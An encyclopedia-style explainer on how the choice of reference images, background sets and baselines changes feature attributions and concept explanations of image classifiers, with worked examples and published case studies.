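# Dataset bias in model interpretation: how the choice of reference images changes what an explanation says about a classifier

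## What is a reference dataset, and which explanations depend on one?

Dataset bias in model interpretation is the effect that the choice of images has on an explanation of an image classifier. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "wolf", "husky" and "fox". Its designers train it on labelled examples instead of writing rules for telling the categories apart, so researchers have devised methods for finding out what it relies on. Many of these methods need a collection of other images as well as the classifier. Changing the collection can change the explanation, even if the classifier stays the same. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, called this dependence a blind spot in the monitoring and auditing of models.

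### What a classifier computes

Researchers developed most of the methods discussed here for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass the pixel values of an image through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, also called neurons, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. A unit in a convolutional layer repeats its computation at every position in the image. This produces a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern the unit responds to.

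The final layer has one unit per category, and that unit's activation is the class score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of those powers over all categories. Suppose a photograph gets scores of 5 for wolf, 3 for husky and 1 for fox. The probability of wolf is about 0.87. If the husky and fox scores each fall by 2, the probability of wolf rises to 0.98, although its score has not changed. Because a search that maximises the probability can succeed just by lowering the scores of other classes, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used class scores when they searched for an image to represent a class.

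A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular photograph received a high wolf score. The most common form is a feature attribution, which gives each pixel or region a number for its share of the class score, relative to some reference. A global explanation covers the classifier's general behaviour, such as which objects in a scene tend to raise the score for "bedroom", or what a particular unit responds to. Most explanations of finished models are local because there is no general way to summarise everything a complicated model does, according to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022).

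### The reference dataset

A reference dataset is any set of images, other than the image being explained, that a method uses to produce an explanation. Bordt and colleagues use the term in a study of decisions about people, such as loan refusals, where the data are tables, but the same idea applies to images. They note that the reference dataset may or may not be the training data.

Whether a set of images is a reference dataset depends on how it is used. Designers fit the classifier to the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set. Either set can also serve as a reference dataset, as can images that were used for neither purpose. Woźnica and colleagues accordingly include a separate category, "exploratory data", alongside training and validation data in their diagram of a model's life cycle.

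The usual reference dataset depends on the method. Analysts looking for images that strongly activate a unit usually search the training or test set. For methods that name concepts, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) write in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the reference dataset is typically not the training set, and that researchers have chosen it based almost entirely on which datasets have concept labels. That criterion is convenient but unrelated to the classifier.

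Whether two datasets contain similar images matters more than whether they share a name. *RelShap* (2026), a paper on one family of attribution methods, argues that choosing between the training data and the full data has negligible impact on explanations when the two distributions agree, and that the risk comes from reference data that differ substantially from the training data. The argument is sound within its limits, but it assumes that the training data and the full data are similar. Images collected elsewhere for other purposes may not resemble the training data.

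A reference dataset can also be a single image, called a baseline, against which a method compares the input. The baseline might be black, grey, blurred or a real photograph. The attribution method Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

### Four jobs for reference images

To measure how much a region of a photograph contributes to a class score, a method can replace the region's pixels and see how the score changes. It can't simply delete them, because the classifier needs a value for every pixel. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) addresses this problem in SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value credits each player in a team with the average of what that player adds, over all the orders in which the players could join. In SHAP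 the players are features, which are pixels or regions in a photograph.

The software keeps some regions as they are, fills the others with values from a set of reference images called the background set, and records the average class score. It then restores one more region and records the change in the score. A region's attribution is the average of this change over all orders in which the regions can be restored. The base value is the average score when every region is filled in, and the attributions add up to the difference between the base value and the score of the intact photograph. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires the filled-in values to be consistent with the regions that were kept. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, so a filled-in image may show a wolf's head above a kitchen floor.

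A SHAP explanation depends on the background set even when the calculation is exact. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background set as part of the estimand, the quantity being estimated, so two background sets define two different target values. The difference can be small. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which studies signals rather than images, a background of zeros and a background of averages mostly gave similar results. A set of random training samples did marginally better but took much more computation. The same paper calls the effect of the background set under-explored.

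**Naming concepts.** A probe dataset is a reference dataset with concept labels such as "dog" or "sky", which analysts use to name what a classifier or one of its units responds to. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled one called Broden from several existing collections. Its labels, most of them drawn pixel by pixel, include 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 kinds of object, among other concepts. Their method runs every Broden image through the network and, for each unit, finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges each of the unit's activation maps to the size of the image and marks the areas above the threshold. For each concept, it divides the number of pixels in both the marked and labelled areas by the number in either. If the ratio is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for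 that concept. A unit that passes for several concepts is assigned the one with the highest ratio.

Broden supplies the vocabulary for this procedure and also sets the level above which a unit counts as active, which is a quantile over Broden's images. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set", so a unit that responds to something Broden has no label for will score badly, however clear its pattern. Their test with human raters supports this. Among the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels, against 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, and Bau and colleagues note that Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there.

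Concept activation vectors depend on labelled images in a similar way. Each vector is a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images showing a concept from images that do not, so it depends on both sets of images. Explanations of a whole class can also depend on the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier's "hockey arena" class, they got the concepts "ice-rink" and "grandstand" with one probe dataset and "plaything" and "road" with another.

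Some explanations consist of the reference images themselves. The analyst runs a collection of images through the network, ranks them by the activation of a chosen unit or by a class score, and looks at the highest-ranked ones, called the top-activating images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early effort to show what activates the units at each layer. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes looking at the top nine images as the common practice. The collection may lack the images that would activate the unit most, and the images it contains can be ambiguous. If the top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

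An explanation of a whole class can depend on a reference dataset because it averages over the images in it. An analyst computes an attribution map for each photograph, matches up corresponding parts, and averages the results. Suppose the roof light of an ambulance accounts for a tenth of the "ambulance" score whenever it is visible. If the light is visible in ninety of a hundred photographs, its average share is 9 per cent. If it is visible in only twenty, its share is 2 per cent. The classifier is the same in both cases, and every map may be correct, but the averages differ because the photographers included the light more often in one set than in the other.

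### Methods that need no reference dataset for a single prediction

The simplest attribution method uses only gradients. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. They take absolute values, keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and display the result as a saliency map. The calculation uses only the classifier and the photograph being explained.

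Some global explanations also need no reference images. The same paper describes a method that starts from a blank image and adjusts its pixels until a class score is high. The result is a generated prototype, an image synthesised by optimisation rather than a photograph selected from a dataset. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) presents a later version of the technique as a route to "data-independent" interpretability.

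LIME is a less clear case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without access to its inner workings. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels. It then makes many copies with random patches blanked out and runs the classifier on each one. Finally, it fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the weight this sum assigns to each patch.

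LIME needs no reference dataset, but it does need a colour to fill the patches it blanks out. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. Either fill acts as a baseline. A patch of fur that already matches the fill hardly changes when LIME blanks it out, so it will get almost no weight even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

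Saliency maps and LIME both depend on a reference dataset once someone pools their results. Woźnica and colleagues point out that analysts often combine local explanations from either method into a global one, which depends on the cases included. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a procedure for this called SP-LIME. It explains every item in a given set, scores each feature by the square root of its summed weights across the set, and then picks a few items that together cover the important features with little repetition. They defined the scoring for text, where the same word recurs across documents, but left it open for images because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

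The choice of which documents to explain affected what people concluded. Ribeiro and colleagues asked volunteers to judge from explanations which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. The volunteers chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.

### Bias in the classifier and bias in the explanation

"Bias" here means a systematic effect of a collection's composition, whether or not it is unfair to anyone. The term "dataset bias" is used for two different problems. A classifier can learn a skewed pattern from its training images, in which case its designers have to retrain it. Reference images can also skew an explanation when nothing is wrong with the classifier, and retraining does not fix that.

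Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a biased classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. LIME, which used no reference images, correctly highlighted the snow. Among 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw the explanations, and 25 did so afterwards.

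A second classifier might have a wolf score that depends only on the animal. An analyst looks for its nine top-activating images in a wildlife album where all the wolves happen to stand in snow. All nine images show snow, so the analyst may well report that the classifier relies on it. The album alone causes this mistake. The same album could also yield nine snowy wolves for the bad classifier, so the analyst cannot use these images to tell the two classifiers apart.

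Attributions can shift in the same way, as Bordt and colleagues showed with an artificial dataset of two population groups. They explained one decision about a member of the first group twice, using the same classifier. Changing the reference dataset from that group alone to both groups moved the attribution almost completely from one feature to the other.

The two biases can also hide each other. Suppose someone explains the snow-detecting classifier using SHAP with a background set of only winter landscapes. The software replaces any snow it removes with other snow, so the wolf score barely changes and the snow receives an attribution near zero. With summer meadows as the background set, the score would drop and the attribution would show that the classifier relies on snow.

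## How does a reference image enter an attribution map?

With winter landscapes as the reference images, the snow did not show up in the attribution map because attribution methods measure differences. They divide the difference between the photograph's class score and the reference's score among the pixels, and a pixel that is the same in both images gets no share. Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the images differently, but both formulas include the reference.

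### The formula for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, based Integrated Gradients on an observation about blame. People who call something a cause are comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, the baseline plays the part of "without it". The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha\right] (x_i - x'_i)$$

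The function $f$ turns an image into a class score. Pixel $i$ has the value $x_i$ in the photograph $x$ and $x'_i$ in the baseline $x'$. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and software usually adds up their attributions before drawing the map. The image $z_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)x' + \alpha x$ is a blend that goes from the baseline when $\alpha$ is 0 to the photograph when $\alpha$ is 1. The derivative measures how fast the class score changes as pixel $i$ alone increases, and the integral averages this rate over all the blends. Multiplying the average rate by $x_i - x'_i$ converts it into an amount of class score.

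A computer approximates the integral with a sum. It makes evenly spaced blends of the reference and input images, runs a backward pass through the network for each one, averages the derivatives and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends were usually enough to get within 5 per cent of the exact value.

The blends solve a problem with simple saliency maps, which use only the derivative at the photograph. For example, suppose a score equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the score rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative at 2 is zero, so a saliency map gives the input no importance. Along the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline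 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score.

The scores of real networks also flatten out in this way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted the scores of blends for Inception V4, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The score for the correct category climbed while $\alpha$ was small and then barely changed, so most of the credit came from blends close to the baseline.

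### Completeness

The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness, and it follows from calculus. When $\alpha$ increases by a tiny amount, every pixel moves slightly from its baseline value towards its value in the photograph. Each pixel contributes its movement times the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, and the score changes by the sum of these contributions. Adding up one pixel's contributions from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives its attribution, so the attributions of all the pixels sum to the total rise in the score.

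Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline. This holds for any baseline, so it cannot show that a baseline is a good one. Analysts use it to check whether they have taken enough steps along the path from the baseline to the image. If the attributions don't add up to the difference, they need more steps.

The baseline determines how much credit there is to distribute. If a photograph scores 10, a baseline that scores 2 leaves 8 to distribute, and one that scores 6 leaves 4. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output near zero so that people could read the attributions as shares of the output. They were considering outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Class scores, however, can be negative, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so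 a class score of zero has no special meaning.

The same paper points out that a low output isn't enough. Someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it an "elephant" output of zero. If that photograph were used as the baseline, the attributions could reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also wanted the baseline to contain no signal.

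### Shapley values with a background set

SHAP restores whole regions one at a time instead of blending images. In symbols, the attribution of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{r \in B} f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ regions, and $S$ is the set of regions the software has already restored. $B$ is the background set, and $r$ is one image in it. $(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ is an image that takes the regions in $S$ from the photograph and the rest from $r$. The software scores one such composite for each image in $B$, and $v(S)$ is the average score. The square bracket is the amount that restoring region $i$ adds to this average. The fraction in front is the probability that a random order puts exactly the regions in $S$ before $i$. If there are only two regions,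 each order has a probability of one half.

Completeness also holds here, with the background set's average score replacing the baseline's score. A background set of one image works as a single baseline.

The number of combinations doubles with every added region. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Software for images therefore groups pixels into regions, samples some of the combinations, or does both.

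Sarpong and Commey consider the definition of $v$ often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. The formula above uses the common shortcut of treating regions as independent, so its results for neighbouring parts of a photograph can differ from those given by Lundberg and Lee's stricter definition. An analyst can therefore change a Shapley explanation by changing the background set or the rule for drawing from it.

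Both methods score artificial images. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that composites of an input and a baseline could produce misleading attributions because the network had seen nothing like them in training. Their own method is open to a similar objection, since an even blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Sturmfels and colleagues note that blended images also generally fall outside the training distribution.

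### Why a black baseline cannot credit black pixels

If pixel $i$ has the same value in the photograph and the baseline, then $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and its attribution is zero, however large the derivatives are. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues show this in a photograph of a killer whale, where Integrated Gradients leaves the black parts of the animal dark on the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera. Nearly black pixels also get little attribution, because the formula multiplies their derivatives by a number close to zero.

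Choosing another colour only changes which pixels can't receive attribution. With a white baseline, the whale's black skin can receive attribution, but its white patches can't. Shapley values have the same limitation. If a region looks identical in the photograph and in every background image, restoring it changes nothing, so its attribution is zero.

A feature that equals its reference value gets no credit by design. Sarpong and Commey list this rule among the axioms of attribution under the name "missingness". It is reasonable if the reference value means the feature is missing, but a black pixel in a photograph of a whale is part of the whale. Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a medical model that has learned low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal, a baseline of zero gives blood sugar no importance.

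Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) included a test for such cases in *XAI-Units*, their benchmark for attribution methods, and gave a heart rate of zero as an example. They calculated the benchmark's correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, so these attributions also depend on a reference.

Leaving out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ can avoid the zeros. Sankaran's course notes *Saliency Maps* (2026) write the formula this way, as an average of gradients along the path. A black pixel can then get a nonzero value, but the values no longer add up to the gap between the two scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* prefers the full formula because it satisfies completeness.

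A pixel can have zero attribution either because the classifier ignores it or because it matches the baseline. Both cases look the same on the map, so someone who sees a dark region needs to know what the baseline looked like there.

### A bird, a wing and some sky

A small example shows how much the choice of reference can change an attribution. Suppose a classifier computes its bird score as 3 × wing + 2 × sky, where wing and sky measure how strongly each feature appears, from 0 to 1. The photograph we want to explain has a wing value of 0.8 and a sky value of 0.9, so its score is 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2.

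Every available reference image has a wing value of 0.3. Some are photographs of open sky, with a sky value of 0.9, and the rest are of forest, with a sky value of 0.1. A sky photograph scores 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7 and a forest photograph scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

The derivative of this score is 3 for wing and 2 for sky, whatever the blend. Integrated Gradients therefore multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's difference from the reference. Shapley values follow the same formula but use the average reference value instead of a single one, as Lundberg and Lee note for all models of this form.

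Wing has an attribution of 3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5 against every reference image. Sky has an attribution of 2 × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0 against a sky photograph and 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 against a forest photograph. If a share $p$ of the background set are sky photographs and the rest are forest photographs, the average sky value is $0.9p + 0.1(1 - p)$, and the attribution of sky is $1.6(1 - p)$.

| Share of sky photographs | Average reference score | Wing | Sky | Sum of attributions |
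|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The classifier is the same in every row and gives sky a weight of 2. The attributions in each row sum to 4.2 minus the average reference score, so every row satisfies completeness. Yet an analyst with only sky photographs would report that sky contributed nothing, while one with only forest photographs would rank sky above the wing. The wing's percentage share would also fall from 100 to 48 per cent, although its attribution stays at 1.5.

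All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Sky gets zero against other sky photographs because it can't explain why this photograph scores higher than they do. Against forest photographs, sky explains slightly more than half of the gap in score, so the zero is not evidence that the classifier ignores sky.

### When features interact

In this example, the reference sky value affects only the attribution of sky, because the score adds the two features. Many classifiers combine features in ways that make one matter more when another is present. If the bird score is instead wing × sky, the same photograph scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The reference now has a wing value of 0, so it scores 0 whatever its sky value.

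The derivative of this score with respect to wing is the sky value. On the path from a reference with sky at 0.9, the sky value never changes, so wing gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and sky gets nothing. On the path from a reference with sky at 0.1, the sky value climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 and averages 0.5, so wing gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Sky gets the remaining 0.32, which is its change of 0.8 times the average wing value of 0.4.

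Shapley values give the same result through a different calculation. With the forest reference, restoring wing before sky adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and restoring it after sky adds the full 0.72. Wing's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.40.

Changing only the reference's sky cuts the wing's attribution by almost half. The attributions sum to 0.72 in both cases, so a completeness check would not reveal the shift. The rest of the reference image therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the pixels on the bird.

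Sarpong and Commey use a similar example, the product of two features that both equal 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, each feature gets an attribution of one half. When they raise the baseline of the first feature to 1, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. They regard both results as valid because each comes from a different comparison.

Two methods can also disagree when they share a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two feature values, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

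### Expected gradients: averaging over many baselines

If any single baseline has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed a version of Integrated Gradients called expected gradients, which averages over baselines from a dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_\alpha)\,(x_i - x'_i) \right]$$

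Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $z_\alpha$ is again the blend of $x'$ and $x$. The software picks a random image $x'$ from the dataset, usually the training set, and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It blends $x'$ and $x$ in that proportion, computes the derivative of the score at the blend, and multiplies it by $x - x'$. It repeats this with new random choices and averages the results. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines.

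Choosing the baseline and the blend together saves a lot of computation. Erion and colleagues wanted to penalise undesirable attributions while a network was still training, and computing a full path from several baselines at every step would have been too slow. They found that one random reference image per training image was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. An accurate map of one photograph needs many more reference images. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples and found that expected gradients still converged more slowly than Integrated Gradients with one baseline.

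The method removes the blindness to a particular colour. A black pixel on the whale gets credit from every reference image that has a lighter pixel in the same place, if the class score responds to the change. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) argues that averaging makes one baseline less likely to dominate the result. It applies the same idea to Shapley values and to DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on the input with those on a reference image.

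Erion and colleagues say that their method avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline, but it still requires choosing a dataset. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. The table for the bird suggests that it does, since expected gradients give the same attributions for that score. If the reference images are all sky photographs, sky still gets zero attribution, and every change in the mixture of images changes the result.

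Averaging over reference images can also produce zeros. Suppose the photograph in the additive example had a sky value of 0.5, and half the reference images showed sky and half showed forest. Sky would get −0.8 against each sky photograph and +0.8 against each forest photograph. These scores average to zero, even though no reference image has the same sky value as the photograph and the classifier uses sky throughout. An additive score misses features that match the baseline's colour when there is one baseline, and features that match the dataset's average when scores are averaged over a dataset.

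*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) makes a different criticism, finding that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible, since a photograph's background will usually differ from those of randomly chosen images. But the classifier may use a background that a person would consider irrelevant. If the class score did not depend on the sky at all, its derivative with respect to the sky pixels would be zero in every blend, and so would their attribution. A background that is bright in the attribution map may therefore mean that the classifier uses it, but confirming this requires testing the classifier.

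### What each baseline treats as absent

*GANMEX*, a paper on generating baselines, describes the choice of baseline as typically an afterthought, with most methods defaulting to an image of one uniform value. Each baseline represents the absence of a feature differently, and features that match the baseline get little or no credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a **black baseline** shows no objects and matches what people would think of as no signal, and they thought it might give cleaner pictures of edges than random noise. Sankaran's 2026 notes still use it as their example. Apart from the blindness to black, the main objection is that classifiers rarely see such images. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) calls a black image a statistical outlier for most pretrained models. Sarpong and Commey add that the first part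 of the path from such a baseline can pass through inputs where training has not constrained the gradients. This is a problem because the early blends supply most of the credit, as the Inception V4 plots showed.

A mean baseline uses each pixel's average value to represent absence. Sarpong and Commey describe the ImageNet mean as a uniform grey image. The mean can be unlike any real photograph. Explaining a photograph against the mean image also differs from averaging its explanations against many images. Lundberg and Lee show that replacing a background set with its mean requires a linear model, such as the additive bird score.

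An analyst can use this baseline without knowing it. Software often subtracts the average colour of the training images from a photograph before passing it to the network, so a value of zero means that average colour, not black. The code in Sankaran's notes prepares a photograph of a cockatoo this way and then calls Integrated Gradients without naming a baseline. The library, Captum, uses zeros by default, so the baseline is a brownish grey.

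**A blurred copy** of the image can serve as the reference, with missing information represented by the loss of fine detail while the broad layout remains. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi's earlier work on deleting parts of images, and found it an intuitive way to represent missing information. It favours edges and texture. A blurred patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same as the original, so the sky will get very little credit even if the classifier depends on its colour. The analyst also has to choose how strongly to blur.

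To ensure that no pixel matched the baseline and was ignored because of its colour, Sturmfels and colleagues tried the most distant image possible, setting each pixel to whichever end of the permitted range was further from its value in the photograph. But the result looks like a harsh photographic negative and still shows the outline of the object, so it represents missing information poorly.

**Random noise.** A uniform noise image represents unknown pixel values by making every value equally likely. In a single noise image, some pixels will happen to match the photograph and drop out of the map, which leaves speckles. Averaging the maps from many noise images removes the speckles. Neighbouring pixels in the noise are also independent, whereas in real photographs they tend to be alike.

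When the baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, the attribution compares the photograph with slightly altered copies of itself. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* calls this distribution a common choice. With the additive bird score, expected gradients would then give the wing and the sky an average credit of zero, because increases and decreases cancel out. Any credit that remains in a real network must come from the curvature of its score near the photograph or from a limited number of samples.

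**Real photographs.** Using a set of training images as the baseline means treating a missing pixel as one whose value is unknown but likely to be typical of the collection. Sturmfels and colleagues see a theoretical case for this, because supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from one distribution, and the training set is a sample of it. This option also carries the most information about how the images were collected, as the sky and forest photographs illustrate. They compared several of these baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels, but did not name one as the best. Six years later, Sarpong and Commey concluded more generally that no feature attribution is free of assumptions.

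Using a single real photograph as the reference makes the comparison more specific. If the reference in the additive example is another bird with a wing value of 1.0, the wing's attribution is 3 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.6. Wings still raise the classifier's bird score, but the attribution is negative because the wing value is lower in the image being explained than in the reference.

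## How far do attributions move when the reference sample changes, and is the change an error?

The wing's attribution was 1.5 with one set of references and −0.6 with another bird as the reference, although the classifier gave wings a weight of 3 both times. Two analysts who get different attributions for the same photograph may have drawn their references from different populations, such as all wildlife photographs and photographs of birds only. If so, they are estimating different quantities, and more data won't make their attributions agree. If they drew different random samples from the same population, the difference is noise and shrinks as the samples grow.

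### One goalkeeper, three comparisons

Woźnica and colleagues trained a model to predict a footballer's value from his ratings. They used SHAP to explain its prediction for Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper with a rating of 82 for reflexes, and changed only the background set. With all players as the background, his reflexes raised his predicted value more than any other feature. With all goalkeepers, his reflexes still raised it, but by less. With only the most valuable goalkeepers, who tend to have better reflexes than he does, his reflexes lowered it.

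Most footballers have poor goalkeeping reflexes because they play in other positions, so the comparison with all players mainly shows that Lodygin is a goalkeeper. Woźnica and colleagues consider the other two comparisons more useful for advising him on how to raise his value. All three attributions are correct. The negative one means only that 82 is low for that group, not that better reflexes lower a goalkeeper's value.

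They also explained a loan applicant's predicted score from a model with ten variables about customers' finances. The applicant had defaulted, but his score was close to the median. With all customers as the reference, his monthly income was the most important variable and lowered his predicted chance of repaying. The result was similar with only customers who had repaid. With only customers who had defaulted, income mattered less than his record of payments over 90 days late and the share of his available credit he was using. The attribution for credit use also changed sign.

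The results for all customers and for those who had repaid were similar because most customers had repaid. When the background set includes everyone, the comparison is therefore largely with the most common class.

An attribution's sign can flip even in a model simple enough to check by hand. Woźnica and colleagues define a credit score as 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. Suppose customers who default have average wages of 25 and savings of 40, customers who repay have averages of 75 and 60, and the applicant has wages of 40 and savings of 35. (The paper prints each pair in the opposite order, but that would put the applicant's wages below both averages, which doesn't fit the signs it reports.) Relative to customers who repaid, wages contribute 5/3 × (40 − 75) = −58.3 and savings contribute 2/3 × (35 − 60) = −16.7. If only a fifth of all customers repay, the overall averages are 35 for wages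 and 44 for savings. Relative to that population, wages contribute +8.3 and savings −6. Wages are the larger contribution in both comparisons, but they count against the applicant in the first and in his favour in the second.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found the same dependence in a neural network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a physical system that is a standard example of chaos. The solutions to its three equations trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. The network predicts the three variables a short time ahead from their current values, almost perfectly on test data. The researchers ran Integrated Gradients on thousands of points on the butterfly and coloured each point by the size of its attributions.

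With the average state as the baseline, attributions looked roughly alike in the two lobes. With an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, they were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe, where the variables differ most from the baseline. "Neither picture is wrong", Higgs and colleagues write, because the network and the method are the same and only the question differs. They warn that a variable can look important only because its value is far from the baseline.

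When SHAP's background consisted of real states close to the one being explained, its attributions resembled a saliency map, with high values near the crossing between the lobes, where small changes decide which lobe the system enters. With such similar references, the attributions mostly showed how sensitive the forecast was to small changes.

### A temperature map against four references

None of these cases uses images, but Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, made a similar comparison with a world temperature map of 10,512 pixels, which is much closer to an image. They trained a small network on climate simulations to estimate the global mean temperature from one year's map. The correct answer was an average over many simulations, so the network had to ignore natural swings such as El Niño. Its average error on test data was 0.068°C.

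The network estimated 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022. The researchers explained this estimate against four references, using both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

| Reference map | Output for the reference | Difference to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
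| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Completeness explains part of the change, since the attributions have to add up to a much larger difference in the network's output with the zero reference. That map needed a colour scale five times as wide as the others. The pattern also changed. The Himalayas were among the most important regions with the 1850–1880 reference but unremarkable with zero, while much of the deep tropics stood out only with zero. In this experiment, the choice of reference affected the maps far more than the choice of method. The two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference, which Mamalakis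 and colleagues attribute to the network's simplicity and a nearly linear task.

The attributions depended on what the network had learned as well as on the choice of reference. The 2025 map had a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern Pacific that the 2022 map lacked, yet that region received little attribution. The Arctic also received little, although it had warmed a great deal since 1850–1880. The network had apparently learned to ignore El Niño and to put little weight on the far north, where temperatures vary a lot from year to year.

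### Do classifiers need only one reference?

Mamalakis and colleagues doubt that classifiers need several references. Their own network predicts a temperature, so the user has to choose what to compare the prediction with. In a classifier, the other classes already provide a comparison, such as husky for a photograph of a wolf. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that one reference should be enough for a classifier, provided the reference contains no information and the classifier assigns every class the same probability when given it.

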